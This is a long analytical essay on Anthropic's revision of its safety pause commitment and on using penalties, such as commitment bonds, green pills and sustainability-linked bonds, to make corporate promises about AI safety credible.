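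The written policy always allowed amendments, so anyone who thought the promise was permanent was relying partly on what employees said. This weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a written promise, but the company may still have benefited from a false impression, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Mowshowitz is most concerned about later promises. Many people had earlier understood Anthropic to say it would not advance the state of the art in AI, which it later did. Having seen two such assurances fail, he treats the new commitments as statements of intent. Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a promise is wrong. Mowshowitz replies that the threat of public anger was what enforced the old policy, and that nothing will enforce the next one if outsiders stop getting angry.

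Each side gives the other some credit. Karnofsky says it is fair to worry that vague policies leave room for self-serving reasoning. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly breaking the promise later. He agrees that the old policy produced somewhat stronger safeguards and led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. He also promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. The six-week delay in November 2026 goes some way towards meeting that condition, although six weeks is hardly an extended period.

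GovAI disliked the change at first but ended up closer to Anthropic's side. It agreed with the critics that the pause commitment had made releasing a model without adequate protection more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. It also thought a real pause would have been a credible warning, and that a published report admitting to high risk would cause less alarm. But it saw only three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. It preferred the third as the most honest. GovAI also thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up very much, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

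Chris Painter, METR's director, liked the new emphasis on published risk reports but worried about losing a fixed threshold for action. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises by small steps and no single step causes alarm.

Hardly anyone in this debate wanted Anthropic to keep its promise simply because it had made one. Habryka, one of the harshest critics, called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking its word. On this view, the 2023 promise should have been revocable, but breaking it should have had consequences for the company.

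### When does one firm's restraint make the world less safe?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Whether he is right depends partly on where the danger comes from. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company's next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 3% chance. If only the first such model matters, because its builder shapes everything that follows, a pause that lets the rival build it first raises the risk from 1% to 3%.

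Suppose instead that each model is dangerous in its own right and the rival will build one regardless. The careful company then lowers the combined risk from about 4% to 3% by staying out. Staying out does harm only if it makes the rival's model more dangerous by over one percentage point, perhaps because the careful company can no longer do safety research that the rival would have copied.

A pause, then, generally backfires only if rivals are close behind, less careful, and willing to keep going, and if it fails to persuade them or their governments to slow down. A long pause is more likely to meet these conditions than a short one. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A pause of several years would therefore almost certainly give up the lead, while one of six weeks might not.

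Companies are poor judges of whether their rivals are less careful. Lawfare points out that each may believe itself more careful than the others and so conclude that it should carry on. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no company stopped.

It is harder to say whether a pause would persuade anyone. Karnofsky thought that in the political climate of early 2026 a lone pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and hire. He thinks some companies would welcome a competitor's pause, so he rejects the idea that they would all prefer to slow down together if they could trust each other. He adds that an offer to call off a race is most believable from the leader, so a company that falls behind may lose influence over the rules.

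Some later events suggest more willingness to cooperate. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a fear among American companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails when Anthropic delayed its training in November. A company gives up little by supporting a call for rules, so this does not show that OpenAI would slow down too.

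Even if the argument about rivals is correct, it does not fully justify version 3.0. The previous version already had an escape clause in case a careless competitor crossed a dangerous threshold first. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to go first. Anthropic says in the new policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky answers that if Anthropic had waited and used the escape clause at the last moment, nobody would have been alarmed, and other companies would have learned that they could scrap such promises once they became inconvenient. This is a good reason to announce a change early, but a weaker reason to drop the condition that a rival must go first.

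### Promises with conditions attached

Several kinds of promise fall between an irrevocable commitment and complete freedom. Karnofsky described the best known, the "if-then commitment", in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research organisation. The company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. People who disagree about when the danger will arise can all accept this commitment, because it requires little of the company until then.

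Karnofsky's example is a model that could coach a malicious amateur, with perhaps $50,000 and six months, to a better than 10% chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Nobody can run that experiment, so companies mostly test whether the model can answer questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails these easier tests is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. If a company promises to halt only once the danger is proven, it could release increasingly capable models for years while it waited for proof. A promise to halt as soon as a model passes the easy tests may stop harmless models.

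A promise can also depend on what competitors do. Suppose three companies each promise to delay training until they can show that their models are safe, but only if the other two have already shown this for theirs. If none has, each waits for the others and no promise takes effect, even though all three would have accepted a joint delay. They could avoid this by promising to pause unless they had evidence that a rival was being careless. Karnofsky opposes such terms because companies know too little about each other's models and safeguards, and might have to accept a costly pause that nobody considered useful.

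Escape clauses let a company out of its promise in stated circumstances. METR's original wording, which Karnofsky reproduces, let a company continue only if it believed that the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The company would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Companies can abuse such a clause by comparing themselves with everyone else. For example, ten companies could each truthfully say that they added only a tenth of the danger, and all ten could go ahead.

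Requiring an outside body to approve the use of an escape clause would make it harder for a company to abandon a commitment, but only if the company had no easier way out. Anthropic never used its escape clause but instead amended the policy, which did not require the trust's consent. The rule for amending a policy therefore needs to be as demanding as the rule for using its escape clause.

An expiry date limits the damage a bad promise can do, and a company that lets a promise lapse on schedule has not broken it. But a company can plan around the date. If it promises not to train a model above a certain size before 2028, it can spend 2027 buying chips and preparing data, then start training on January 1. The promise would delay the model slightly and might lapse just before the danger it was meant to prevent.

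### A price or a lock

Each of these forms requires somebody to foresee when the promise should apply and when it should not. Karnofsky doubts that he could do this even for a pause he would support. He has a private document describing when a company should pause alone, but he has very little confidence that he could turn it into a workable rule. A disincentive does not require the same foresight, because the company can accept the penalty and change course for reasons nobody predicted.

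Suppose a company promises not to release any model above a certain threshold. If the threshold marks a real danger, releasing such a model would earn the company $2 billion but leave society as a whole $10 billion worse off. If the threshold is a mistake, the release would earn the company $6 billion and leave society $10 billion better off. An irrevocable promise would prevent the release in both cases, whereas a $4 billion penalty for breaking the promise would prevent only the harmful one. Society as a whole would not lose the $4 billion, because someone else would receive it. If there is a 10% chance that the threshold is a mistake, the penalty is worth $1 billion more to society on average than the irrevocable promise, and if the chance is 40%, it is worth $4 billion more.

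The penalty does better here because the company earns more by breaking a mistaken promise than by breaking a sound one. If the dangerous model would also earn $6 billion, a $4 billion penalty would prevent neither release and a $7 billion penalty would prevent both. This is a serious problem for AI, where the most profitable models may also be the most dangerous. If no penalty can prevent only the dangerous release, and the possible harm and benefit are equally large, preventing both releases is better whenever the threshold is more likely to be right than wrong.

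A large penalty would also recreate the pressure that Karnofsky felt under the old policy. A company that would owe billions if its model crossed a threshold has a strong incentive to conclude that the model did not cross it, so someone outside the company should make that judgement.

Irrevocable promises make most sense where later knowledge is unlikely to show they were mistaken. A company could permanently promise to admit outside evaluators, to publish its risk assessments with dangerous details removed, and not to punish staff who report violations. These promises would hardly slow it down, so its rivals would gain little from them. It is much harder to know in advance when a company should stop training or hold back a model. The less anyone knows about that, the stronger the case for penalising a broken promise instead of making the promise impossible to break.

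## How can a penalty do the work of a binding promise?

A penalty holds a company to a promise only if breaking the promise costs at least as much as it earns. Let G be the company's gain from breaking the promise, F the penalty, p the chance that the company ends up paying it, and R its other losses, such as customers who no longer trust it. A company that cares only about its expected profit will keep the promise when

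p × F + R ≥ G.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company has promised not to release a model before an outside evaluator has tested it. Skipping the test would earn the company $300 million. The penalty is $500 million, the company has a 50% chance of having to pay it, and the damage to its reputation would cost another $100 million. So breaking the promise would cost $350 million on average (0.5 × 500 + 100), and the company waits for the test. Then a rival announces a launch date, and the gain from skipping the test rises to $400 million. Breaking the promise would now leave the company $50 million better off on average. To keep the company to its promise, the penalty would have had to be at least $600 million.

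A penalty can discourage a company from breaking a commitment but can't prevent it, because the company can always pay and go ahead. Whoever sets the penalty therefore has to guess how large the temptation may become.

The company can also lower the expected cost of breaking its promise. If lawyers cut the chance of payment from 50% to 35%, the expected cost would fall to $275 million, and breaking the promise would be profitable at the original gain of $300 million. Delay could also make it profitable. If the company could put off paying for five years, and discounted future money at 10% a year, the $500 million would be equivalent to $310 million today, and the expected cost would be about $255 million. A bankrupt company pays only what it has left. Having an outsider hold a deposit from the start removes the problems of delay and bankruptcy, but lawyers could still reduce the chance that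 the company has to forfeit it.

Wrongful penalties weaken the incentive too. If the company has a 10% chance of paying even when it keeps its promise, breaking the promise adds only 40 percentage points to its risk of paying. The condition becomes (p − q) × F + R ≥ G, where q is the chance of a wrongful penalty. In the example, the left-hand side falls to $300 million, which leaves no margin.

### Hostages, and why some of them failed

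Rulers used to secure treaties by handing over a relative, whom the other side could keep or kill if the ruler broke the agreement. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applies this idea to business contracts. A firm may hesitate to build a factory that only one customer can use, because the customer could later cancel its orders. The customer can reassure the firm by putting something valuable at risk, such as its own investment in equipment that would be useless without the contract.

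The best hostage is worth a lot to the side that gives it and little to the side that holds it. In Williamson's illustration, a king who loves his two daughters equally should hand over the plainer one, because his enemy will be less tempted to keep her. Money is a poor hostage by this standard because it is worth about as much to the holder as to the giver, so whoever would receive a cash penalty may come to hope that the promise is broken.

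Two stories that Friedman retells in *The Hostage Problem* closely fit the condition above. In Norse myth, the god Tyr put his hand in the mouth of the wolf Fenris as a pledge that the gods would untie him. They left him bound, and he bit off the hand. The wolf imposed the full penalty, but F was too small because the gods thought keeping him captive was worth the loss of a hand. In twelfth-century England, King Stephen held the young William Marshal as security for his father John's good behaviour. John broke his word, and Stephen could not bring himself to execute the boy. Friedman thinks Stephen, like the wolf, overestimated what his hostage was worth to the other side, but adds that John might have hesitated if Stephen had been a harder man. When an enforcer is known to be merciful, p is small even if F is large.

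### Getting paid to take the risk

Promising to forfeit money is expensive even for people who intend to keep the promise, because they may fail anyway. *Compensating Commitments* (Abramowicz and Ayers, 2010), a legal article about "commitment bonds", proposes reducing that expense by letting the person who makes the promise sell the right to receive the forfeited money.

Their example is someone who wants to lose thirty pounds in a year. She has a 10% chance of succeeding with nothing at stake and a 40% chance if failure would cost her $10,000. Normally she would have to decide whether the better odds were worth a 60% risk of losing $10,000. But she can sell the right to collect the $10,000 if she fails. A buyer should be willing to pay nearly $6,000 for that right, so the arrangement costs her almost nothing on average. Her incentive is as strong as before, because she keeps the buyer's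 payment either way and failing still leaves her $10,000 worse off than succeeding.

The money can also change hands at other times without altering the incentive:

| Version | At the start | If she succeeds | If she fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays first | +$6,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| Buyer pays only on success | $0 | +$6,000 | −$4,000 |
| She leaves a deposit | −$4,000 | +$10,000 | $0 |

In the last version, she hands over $10,000 but receives the buyer's $6,000 at once, so she is $4,000 out of pocket until she succeeds. These versions differ mainly in who has to trust whom. With a deposit, the buyer does not have to pursue her for the forfeit, which matters a lot if the party making the promise is a company with a large legal department.

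Larger stakes can cost the buyer less. If putting $20,000 at stake raised her chance of success to 75%, the right to the forfeit would be worth only $5,000, because she would have a 25% chance of failing. Abramowicz and Ayers distinguish between forfeits so severe that they practically remove the choice and milder ones that make people weigh the harm of breaking their word. A penalty can therefore work much like a binding promise as long as it outweighs the temptation to break that promise.

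Auctioning the right to collect the penalty would also produce a public estimate of how likely the company is to break its promise. If an AI company auctioned the right to a $1 billion forfeit and the highest bid was $300 million, the bidders would be estimating that chance at roughly 30%. Employees and regulators could compare that figure with the company's assurances.

Abramowicz and Ayres also apply the scheme to governments, which could promise to pay bondholders a dollar for every dollar of budget deficit. If the United States had done this instead of passing its 1985 budget law, it would have owed more than $250 billion for 1991, and Congress would have had a strong motive to default. Such a debt is easier to enforce against companies, because they cannot change the law that makes them pay.

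### Meet the target or pay

The green pill that Armour and colleagues propose puts a penalty of this kind into a contract. The company picks a measurable target and a date, then signs an agreement that it can perform either by meeting the target or by paying a fixed sum to a named recipient. If it misses the target, it owes the money like any other debt, and nobody has to prove that the failure harmed them. The sum does not depend on the recipient's loss, whereas ordinary damages would give a customer only $10 for a tiny share of a billion-dollar harm.

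The company could, for example, place the payment in escrow, with a neutral holder, and get it back when it meets the target. Or it could give the recipient an option to buy its short-term debt at a deep discount if it misses the target. An option to buy debt worth $100 million for $80 million would cost the company $20 million.

A court might still strike down the payment as excessive agreed damages under the rule against penalty clauses. Armour and colleagues reply that the payment is not an arbitrary punishment, because the company agrees to it to convince climate-conscious investors, who then pay more for its shares or lend to it at lower rates. The company should agree only to a payment whose expected cost matches that benefit. For example, if investors would pay $5 million extra for the promise and the company saw a 20% chance of missing the target, the matching payment would be $25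 million.

This explains why a sensible company would sign, but it doesn't fully answer the legal objection. The rule concerns the recipient's loss, and a recipient with no other connection to the company may lose nothing when the company misses its target. The contract's legal safety therefore depends mainly on its form, and a judge who thought the choice between the two obligations was a sham might treat the payment as a penalty. The reply also implies a ceiling on the payment, and investors may pay far less for a promise than the company could earn by breaking it.

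Armour and colleagues think a green pill would survive the Delaware rule that defeated Quickturn's directors, because later directors could still choose to miss the target and pay, and so would keep all their powers. In *Grimes v. Donald*, another Delaware case, the chief justice observed that a board that decides to make bricks has less freedom to make bottles but has not surrendered its authority. A shareholder might instead claim that the company had wasted its money by promising a large sum for nothing in return. Armour and colleagues answer that courts should judge the bargain as of the day of signing, when the company expected to meet its target and the likely cost of the payment was therefore much lower than its face value.

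A sceptical director could also ask why a company needs to penalise itself for abandoning a strategy it already believes is the most profitable. Proponents of the green pill answer that later shareholders may believe something else. With a $25 million pill in place, even shareholders who care only about profit would need to expect a gain of more than $25 million before changing the plan. The pill also protects the company from the expense of starting a transition, stopping it and starting again each time the oil price moves.

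### NRG's quarter of a percentage point

Some companies already issue debt that works like a green pill. Unlike an ordinary green bond, a sustainability-linked bond lets the company spend the money on anything, but the interest rate rises if the company misses a stated target. The American power company NRG Energy sold the first such bond from a North American issuer in December 2020 to help pay for a takeover. It borrowed $900 million until 2027 at 2.45% interest, and Mayer Brown's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds Provide Boost for Green Finance* (2021) reports that the rate rises to 2.7% if NRG misses its target.

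In August 2021 NRG borrowed another $1.1 billion on similar terms at 3.875%. The penalty is again 0.25 percentage points, or $2.75 million a year. Armour and colleagues put the total at $16.5 million over "the remaining five years", but five years would come to $13.75 million. According to NRG Energy (2021), the higher rate applies "from and including August 15, 2026", and the bonds mature on February 15, 2032. That is five and a half years, or about $15.1 million. The total would be $16.5 million over six years, which would be the right period if the August 2026 date marked the end of the first half-year at the higher rate, as the equivalent date does in NRG's earlier bond.

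On any of these readings the sum is small. NRG's normal interest on the 2021 bonds is about $42.6 million a year, so missing the target would raise the bill by around 6%. The extra $2.75 million is about 0.3% of the $0.9 billion in net income that NRG reported for 2025. Unless the damage to its reputation was severe, NRG would gain by missing the target if that saved it more than about $15 million. Bank loans with similar terms often have even smaller penalties. Armour and colleagues cite a study by Nakita Cuttino that found the interest rate typically changes by 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points, or at most $1 million a year on a $1 billion loan.

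Such bonds are even weaker as evidence of sincerity. If investors accepted 0.1 percentage points less interest on the 2021 bonds because of the climate target, NRG would save $1.1 million a year for ten and a half years, or about $11.6 million. A company that never meant to meet the target would then pay a net cost of only about $3.6 million for the appearance of a commitment. When it later decided whether to cut emissions, it would still face the full $15.1 million penalty, because it would keep the interest savings either way. A penalty can thus give a company some reason to keep its word without being strong evidence that it intends to.

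### Choosing the trigger, the judge and the term

*Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, advises issuers to choose targets that outsiders can measure and verify. NRG Energy's target meets this standard. The company announced that it had to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 31.7 million metric tons, half their 2014 level, by the end of 2025.

A company can meet an easily verified target without achieving the target's purpose. *Easier energy* (Du Chenne, 2021), an article in Deutsche Bank's own magazine about a bond the bank helped to administer, explains that NRG's target stays the same when the company buys or sells businesses. NRG therefore can't raise its allowance through a takeover, but it can make progress by selling a coal plant to someone who keeps burning coal. The article lists the disposal of 20.2 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2017 among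 NRG's steps towards a lower-carbon business. An AI company that had promised not to train a certain kind of model could likewise let a partner train it.

NRG's target is also all or nothing. Missing it by one million tons costs as much as missing it by ten million, so once the company is sure to miss, the bond gives it no reason to keep trying. A payment for each excess ton would preserve the incentive. It would also reduce the temptation to dispute a narrow miss, because less money would depend on a small difference in measurement.

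Somebody has to certify the result. Latham & Watkins say this is typically the company's own independent auditor, whom the company pays. This may be good enough for carbon dioxide emissions, since the figures come from fuel records and meters that others can check. Judging whether a safety test was thorough takes more discretion, which an evaluator who hopes for repeat business will be tempted to use in the company's favour. The recipient of the penalty would have the opposite interest. The parties could agree on a neutral evaluator before signing and set a fee that does not depend on the outcome. NRG also obtained a favourable opinion on its bond from Vigeo Eiris, a ratings firm, but that opinion concerned the design of the target and could not establish whether NRG would meet it.

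The size of the penalty depends on the bond's term as much as on the rate. NRG's 2020 bond lasts seven years, and the test comes at the end of the fifth, so the higher rate applies for only about two years. It costs roughly $4.5 million, less than a third of the penalty on the 2021 bond. Early repayment could shorten this period further. NRG's terms for such bonds allow for a higher redemption fee in place of higher interest, which would prevent the company from escaping the penalty by repaying early. A promise meant to last for decades needs either a very long contract or a series of shorter ones, each signed well before the previous one expires.

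### Who gets the money?

If NRG fails to keep its commitment, it pays its bondholders higher interest, so they gain from the failure. Armour and colleagues point out that investors could exploit this by also buying shares and using the votes to make NRG fail. They call this "dirty voting".

A penalty paid to bondholders can reward an investor for making the company miss its target. Suppose a company would owe its bondholders an extra $400 million for missing a target. An investor buys 5% of the shares, holds half the bonds, and spends $30 million on a campaign to replace directors who support the target. If the campaign succeeds, the investor receives $200 million from the bonds and loses $20 million on the shares, for a net gain of $150 million. Between 2000 and 2007, the average campaign that reached a contested shareholder vote cost about $10 million, and one investor's fight with Procter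 & Gamble in 2017 cost more than $100 million. The penalty on NRG's bonds is too small to make such a campaign worthwhile, but a penalty that small can hold a company only to modest commitments.

The danger is limited because the other shareholders would bear most of the $400 million and so have good reason to vote for meeting the target. They would change sides if missing the target saved the company more than it cost, but in that case the green pill would have failed anyway. Dirty voting matters most when the saving is close to the cost. If missing the target would save $390 million, ordinary shareholders would lose only slightly by voting to miss it, and a determined bondholder might persuade enough of them. Armour and colleagues add that the bond payment need not be large if investors also expect the share price to rise when the company drops its target.

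Their main remedy is to pay a third party that has no votes and no influence over the company. They suggest a supplier of carbon offsets, which are projects meant to cancel out emissions elsewhere. A company that missed its target would have to buy a fixed amount of offsets, which would not count towards the target. It would not matter greatly if the offsets did little for the climate, since their purpose is to make failure expensive. Alternatively, the company could sell the bonds only to investors who are unlikely to push for failure, such as banks that regulation bars from using shares to influence companies. The bond terms would then have to prevent those banks from reselling to anyone else.

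A third party might still forgive the debt for a fraction of the money, so a charity would probably be a safer recipient than a commercial supplier. A charity's directors would find it hard to justify giving up a $500 million claim for $50 million, and a state attorney general could object. People who use forfeits to lose weight sometimes name an organisation they detest, so that failure hurts more. An AI company could do the same by naming a competitor, but the competitor would then have a strong incentive to provoke a breach.

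### Penalties on the people who decide

A company's executives may gain from breaking a promise even when the company loses. Suppose a company worth $100 billion would owe a $500 million penalty for releasing a model early, and its chief executive owns $50 million of its shares. The penalty would lower the value of those shares by only 0.5%, or $250,000, so a $5 million bonus for early release would leave the chief executive better off. Putting $20 million of the chief executive's own pay at risk would reverse this incentive, even with only a 50% chance of losing the money.

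The simplest way to back a promise with a penalty is to hold back part of each executive's pay for several years and cancel it if the company breaks the promise. Under a clawback, the company pays first and demands the money back later, which is harder because the executive may have spent it and can fight the claim in court. NRG Energy lists a clawback policy among the exhibits to its annual report for 2025, as American listed companies generally must. The rules requiring these policies target bonuses based on faulty accounts, so a company that wanted its policy to cover a broken safety promise would have to add that.

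Making executives or directors personally liable for damages often achieves less, though it sounds more severe. Delaware lets companies waive their directors' liability for damages except in cases such as bad faith or a conflict of interest, and Armour and colleagues report that all Delaware companies have done so. Companies also buy insurance that pays on their directors' behalf. A promise of personal liability would mean little unless the company gave up both protections, and good candidates might then refuse to serve.

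All these devices depend on someone being willing to use them against powerful colleagues. The board that approved the breach would have to cancel its own chief executive's pay, and shareholders pleased with the higher profits would be unlikely to insist on it. An outside trustee could instead hold the money, with instructions to give it to charity if a named evaluator reported a breach. However, a buyer who wanted the company to change course could still promise to reimburse the executives and treat their penalties as part of the purchase price.

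Penalties on individuals also lapse when they leave. Murray Auchincloss had not set the production target that BP abandoned under his leadership, and docking his predecessor's pay would not have deterred him. Each new chief executive would have to put money at risk when taking the job. A company could use a green pill to bind itself to this requirement, agreeing to pay a third party if it ever employed a chief executive who had not done so.

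### Does a fine become a price?

Some people will object that a fixed payment gives a company permission to misbehave, as long as it can afford the bill. The usual evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., but the contract specified no consequence for lateness. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, selected at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for parents who came more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. The six centres cancelled the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

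At the centres with the fine, late arrivals averaged 8 a week before the fine and about 16 while it was in force. They did not fall after it ended. The average in the last four weeks was nearly 19, although this further rise was not statistically significant. At the other centres, the average fell gradually from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. Parents may have feared some unstated consequence if they were late too often, such as the centre refusing to keep their child, and then learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. Or parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness, until the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. Either way, parents did not go back to their old behaviour when the fine ended.

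In the condition at the start of this section, the fine raised F but lowered R. Suppose that guilt and worry deterred a parent from being late as much as a 15-shekel fine would. If the actual 10-shekel fine reduced that deterrent to the equivalent of 3 shekels, the total would fall from 15 to 13, and the parent would come late more often. When the centre dropped the fine, only the 3 would remain. A large enough fine would outweigh the lost guilt, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that it would reduce lateness. The fine they studied was small compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter in Israel then earned, or the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking.

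Later evidence suggests that a fine's effect depends on its design. In January 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who were late to collect children from its 32 leisure centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late collections fell by almost 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had involved parents in planning the scheme and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town did all this at once, and the study compares one year with the next rather than with centres that had no fine, so it can't show which feature mattered most.

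*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, reports an online survey about the Haifa situation. Respondents who faced a fine expected to be late less often, and there was no sign that the fine changed how people judged lateness morally. This is weaker evidence than the original study, since people may misjudge what they would do, but it is a reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general law.

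Companies probably feel less guilt than parents do, but they have more to fear from public anger, and a payment could weaken that anger. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the threat of such anger was what enforced Anthropic's old pause commitment. A company that paid a fixed sum might tell its critics that it had honoured its contract. Under a green pill this would be true, because the drafting that avoids the rule against penalty clauses also makes payment a legitimate way to perform the contract.

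The contract can make that defence harder. It could require the company to state publicly, in words agreed beforehand, that it has broken its promise. It could also impose a penalty for every month that an untested model stays on the market, and increase it each month, so that the company can't settle the matter with a single payment.

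## Have such penalties changed behaviour in other industries?

Energy companies, miners and an aircraft maker have faced penalties for missing targets, leaving pollution behind or breaking agreements. The clearest success is a Texas law that made oil drillers insure against damage they could not afford to pay for. Companies that sold climate-linked bonds became less carbon-intensive, but the penalties were probably too small to be the main reason. Boeing broke an agreement with American prosecutors and still avoided a conviction. Companies lose far more market value when they deceive investors than when they pollute.

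### Missed climate targets

Enel, an Italian power company, is the largest corporate issuer of sustainability-linked bonds, the kind NRG sold, and has met some of its targets and missed others. *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) describes a bond that Enel sold in October 2020 at 1% interest. The rate would have risen to 1.25% if renewable sources had made up less than 60% of Enel's generating capacity by 2022, but Enel reported 63%.

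Enel then missed a 2023 target for its direct emissions per unit of electricity generated. Interest rose by 0.25 percentage points on ten bonds, which made up about a third of the €29.5 billion that Enel had raised in this way, according to the pensions magazine IPE. Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* reports that five of those bonds, worth €5.75 billion, had been paying between 0% and 0.5%. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* puts the cost at €25 million a year, or about €96 million in total if Enel repays none of the bonds early.

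Enel had linked loans to the same target, including a €13.5 billion credit line. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the penalty on the credit line was only 0.05 percentage points. Even if Enel had borrowed the full amount, it would have owed €6.75 million more a year.

Enel paid its bondholders the extra interest without trying to avoid it, although it had a good excuse. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Italian and Spanish governments made power companies burn more coal than planned in order to prevent shortages. GlobalCapital thinks that Enel therefore avoided damage to its reputation, which would probably have hurt it more than the extra interest.

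Berrada and colleagues work out when a penalty like this should change a company's decisions. Let F be the penalty, Δp the amount by which extra effort raises the chance of meeting the target, r the interest rate over the period, and c the cost of the effort. A company that cares only about money makes the effort if

Δp × F / (1 + r) > c.

If Enel could have raised its chance of meeting its target from 40% to 80%, the €96 million penalty would, leaving interest aside, have justified spending up to about €38 million (0.4 × 96) to do so. That is very little for a company that has to replace coal plants. Before the miss was confirmed, the energy research group IEEFA had already judged the possible extra interest insignificant to Enel's finances.

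Other issuers have missed targets too. Sustainable Investor's *Missed Targets Show a Debt Market in Transition* reports that the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, which studies climate-related debt, analysed 17 of these bonds in 2024 and found that four had missed their targets. Axpo, Switzerland's largest power producer, had promised to install 1,500 megawatts of renewable capacity by September 2024 and 2,300 by September 2025. It missed both targets and now pays more interest on three bonds, according to Net Zero Investor's *Swiss energy producer Axpo misses SLB targets, triggers coupon step-up*.

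Air France-KLM missed a 2025 climate target and blamed supply problems, engine faults and longer flights caused by geopolitical events. Business Travel News Europe's *Air France-KLM and Accor to pay bond penalties after missing climate goals* gives the penalty as €750 for each bond maturing in May 2026. If each bond had a face value of €100,000, which is common in Europe, the penalty was 0.75%, or €3.75 million on the €500 million borrowed. The hotel group Accor also missed its target and did not explain why in any detail. But the fund manager PIMCO told Sustainable Investor that most of the bonds with targets tested in 2025 were on track to meet them.

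### Were the targets too easy?

Investors have often complained that companies choose targets they are sure to meet. GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* treats the recent failures as proof that this complaint is wrong. The missed targets show that some were hard enough to miss, but 17 bonds are a small sample, and a company can miss an easy target through bad luck.

Outsiders also have difficulty telling how demanding a target is. De Witte (2026), in *Is it time to regulate sustainability-linked bonds?*, points out that a company with a demanding target has no accepted way to distinguish itself from one with an easy target. Many targets also leave out the emissions of suppliers and customers, which are usually the larger share. Some bonds allow the company to repay before the target date, so it may never be held to the target.

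Penalties can also lead companies to promise less. After the run of missed targets in 2025, IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough* predicted that issuers would set more realistic targets. That would be an improvement if the old targets were impossible, but it would also let companies avoid penalties without cutting emissions any faster.

It is unclear whether NRG met its target for the end of 2025, but either result would be a poor test of the penalty. The penalty is small. NRG had also set the target before borrowing any money on these terms, so if it met the target, the bond might have played no part. NRG Energy's *2025 TCFD Report* (2025) dates the board's decision to cut emissions faster to 2019, and ESG Today's *NRG Energy Issues First Sustainability Linked Bond in North America* confirms that the first bond used a goal the company had already announced.

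### Did the bonds reduce emissions?

Berrada and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence. They compared about 100 companies that had issued sustainability-linked bonds by February 2022 with companies that had not, measuring greenhouse gas emissions per unit of revenue before and after the bonds were issued. After issuing a bond, companies reduced this figure by 6 to 7 percentage points a year more than the others did. The average company was reducing it by about 6% a year, so the issuers roughly doubled the usual pace. The difference appeared only after the bonds were sold, which makes it less likely that the issuers were already improving faster.

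However, a company can lower its emissions per unit of revenue simply by earning more. A power company that burns the same coal but sells its electricity at twice the price halves that figure. Energy prices rose sharply in 2021 and 2022, and many of the issuers were utilities. Berrada and colleagues found no consistent effect on total emissions.

The timing does not show what caused the change either. A company that has already decided to close its coal plants can sell a bond this year and close them next year. Its emissions would fall after the sale, just as they would if the penalty had prompted the closures. Existing plans are probably a better explanation than the penalty, which is usually a quarter of a percentage point and seems too small to make a large company cut emissions twice as fast. Berrada and colleagues, however, conclude that the penalty was large enough to motivate the average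 issuer.

Some issuers may have profited whether or not they met their targets. Berrada and colleagues found that, for 36% of the bonds they could price, investors had paid more than the bond would be worth even if the company were certain to miss its target and pay the penalty. Those companies gained more at the start than they could lose later, so selling the bond was not evidence that they intended to meet the target.

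Loans with similar terms have done worse. A study described by SDA Bocconi, a business school in Milan, followed borrowers for up to three years and compared them with similar companies. Loans whose interest rate depended on sustainability targets had no effect on emissions on average. Only 22.5% of the loans had environmental targets that were transparent and measurable, so many borrowers lacked a clear environmental target. Companies that took out green loans, which must pay for environmental projects, cut their emissions, and the cuts grew over time.

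Investors and companies have since lost interest in the bonds. In the European Union, annual sales have fallen by more than two-thirds since 2021. The bonds made up about 0.8% of the €1.8 trillion that EU issuers raised through bonds in 2025, or roughly €14 billion, compared with 15.8% for green bonds. The European Commission must report by December 21, 2026 on whether to regulate them. De Witte doubts that an official label is justified yet, partly because a label cannot replace a price on carbon, which determines how much a climate promise is worth to a company.

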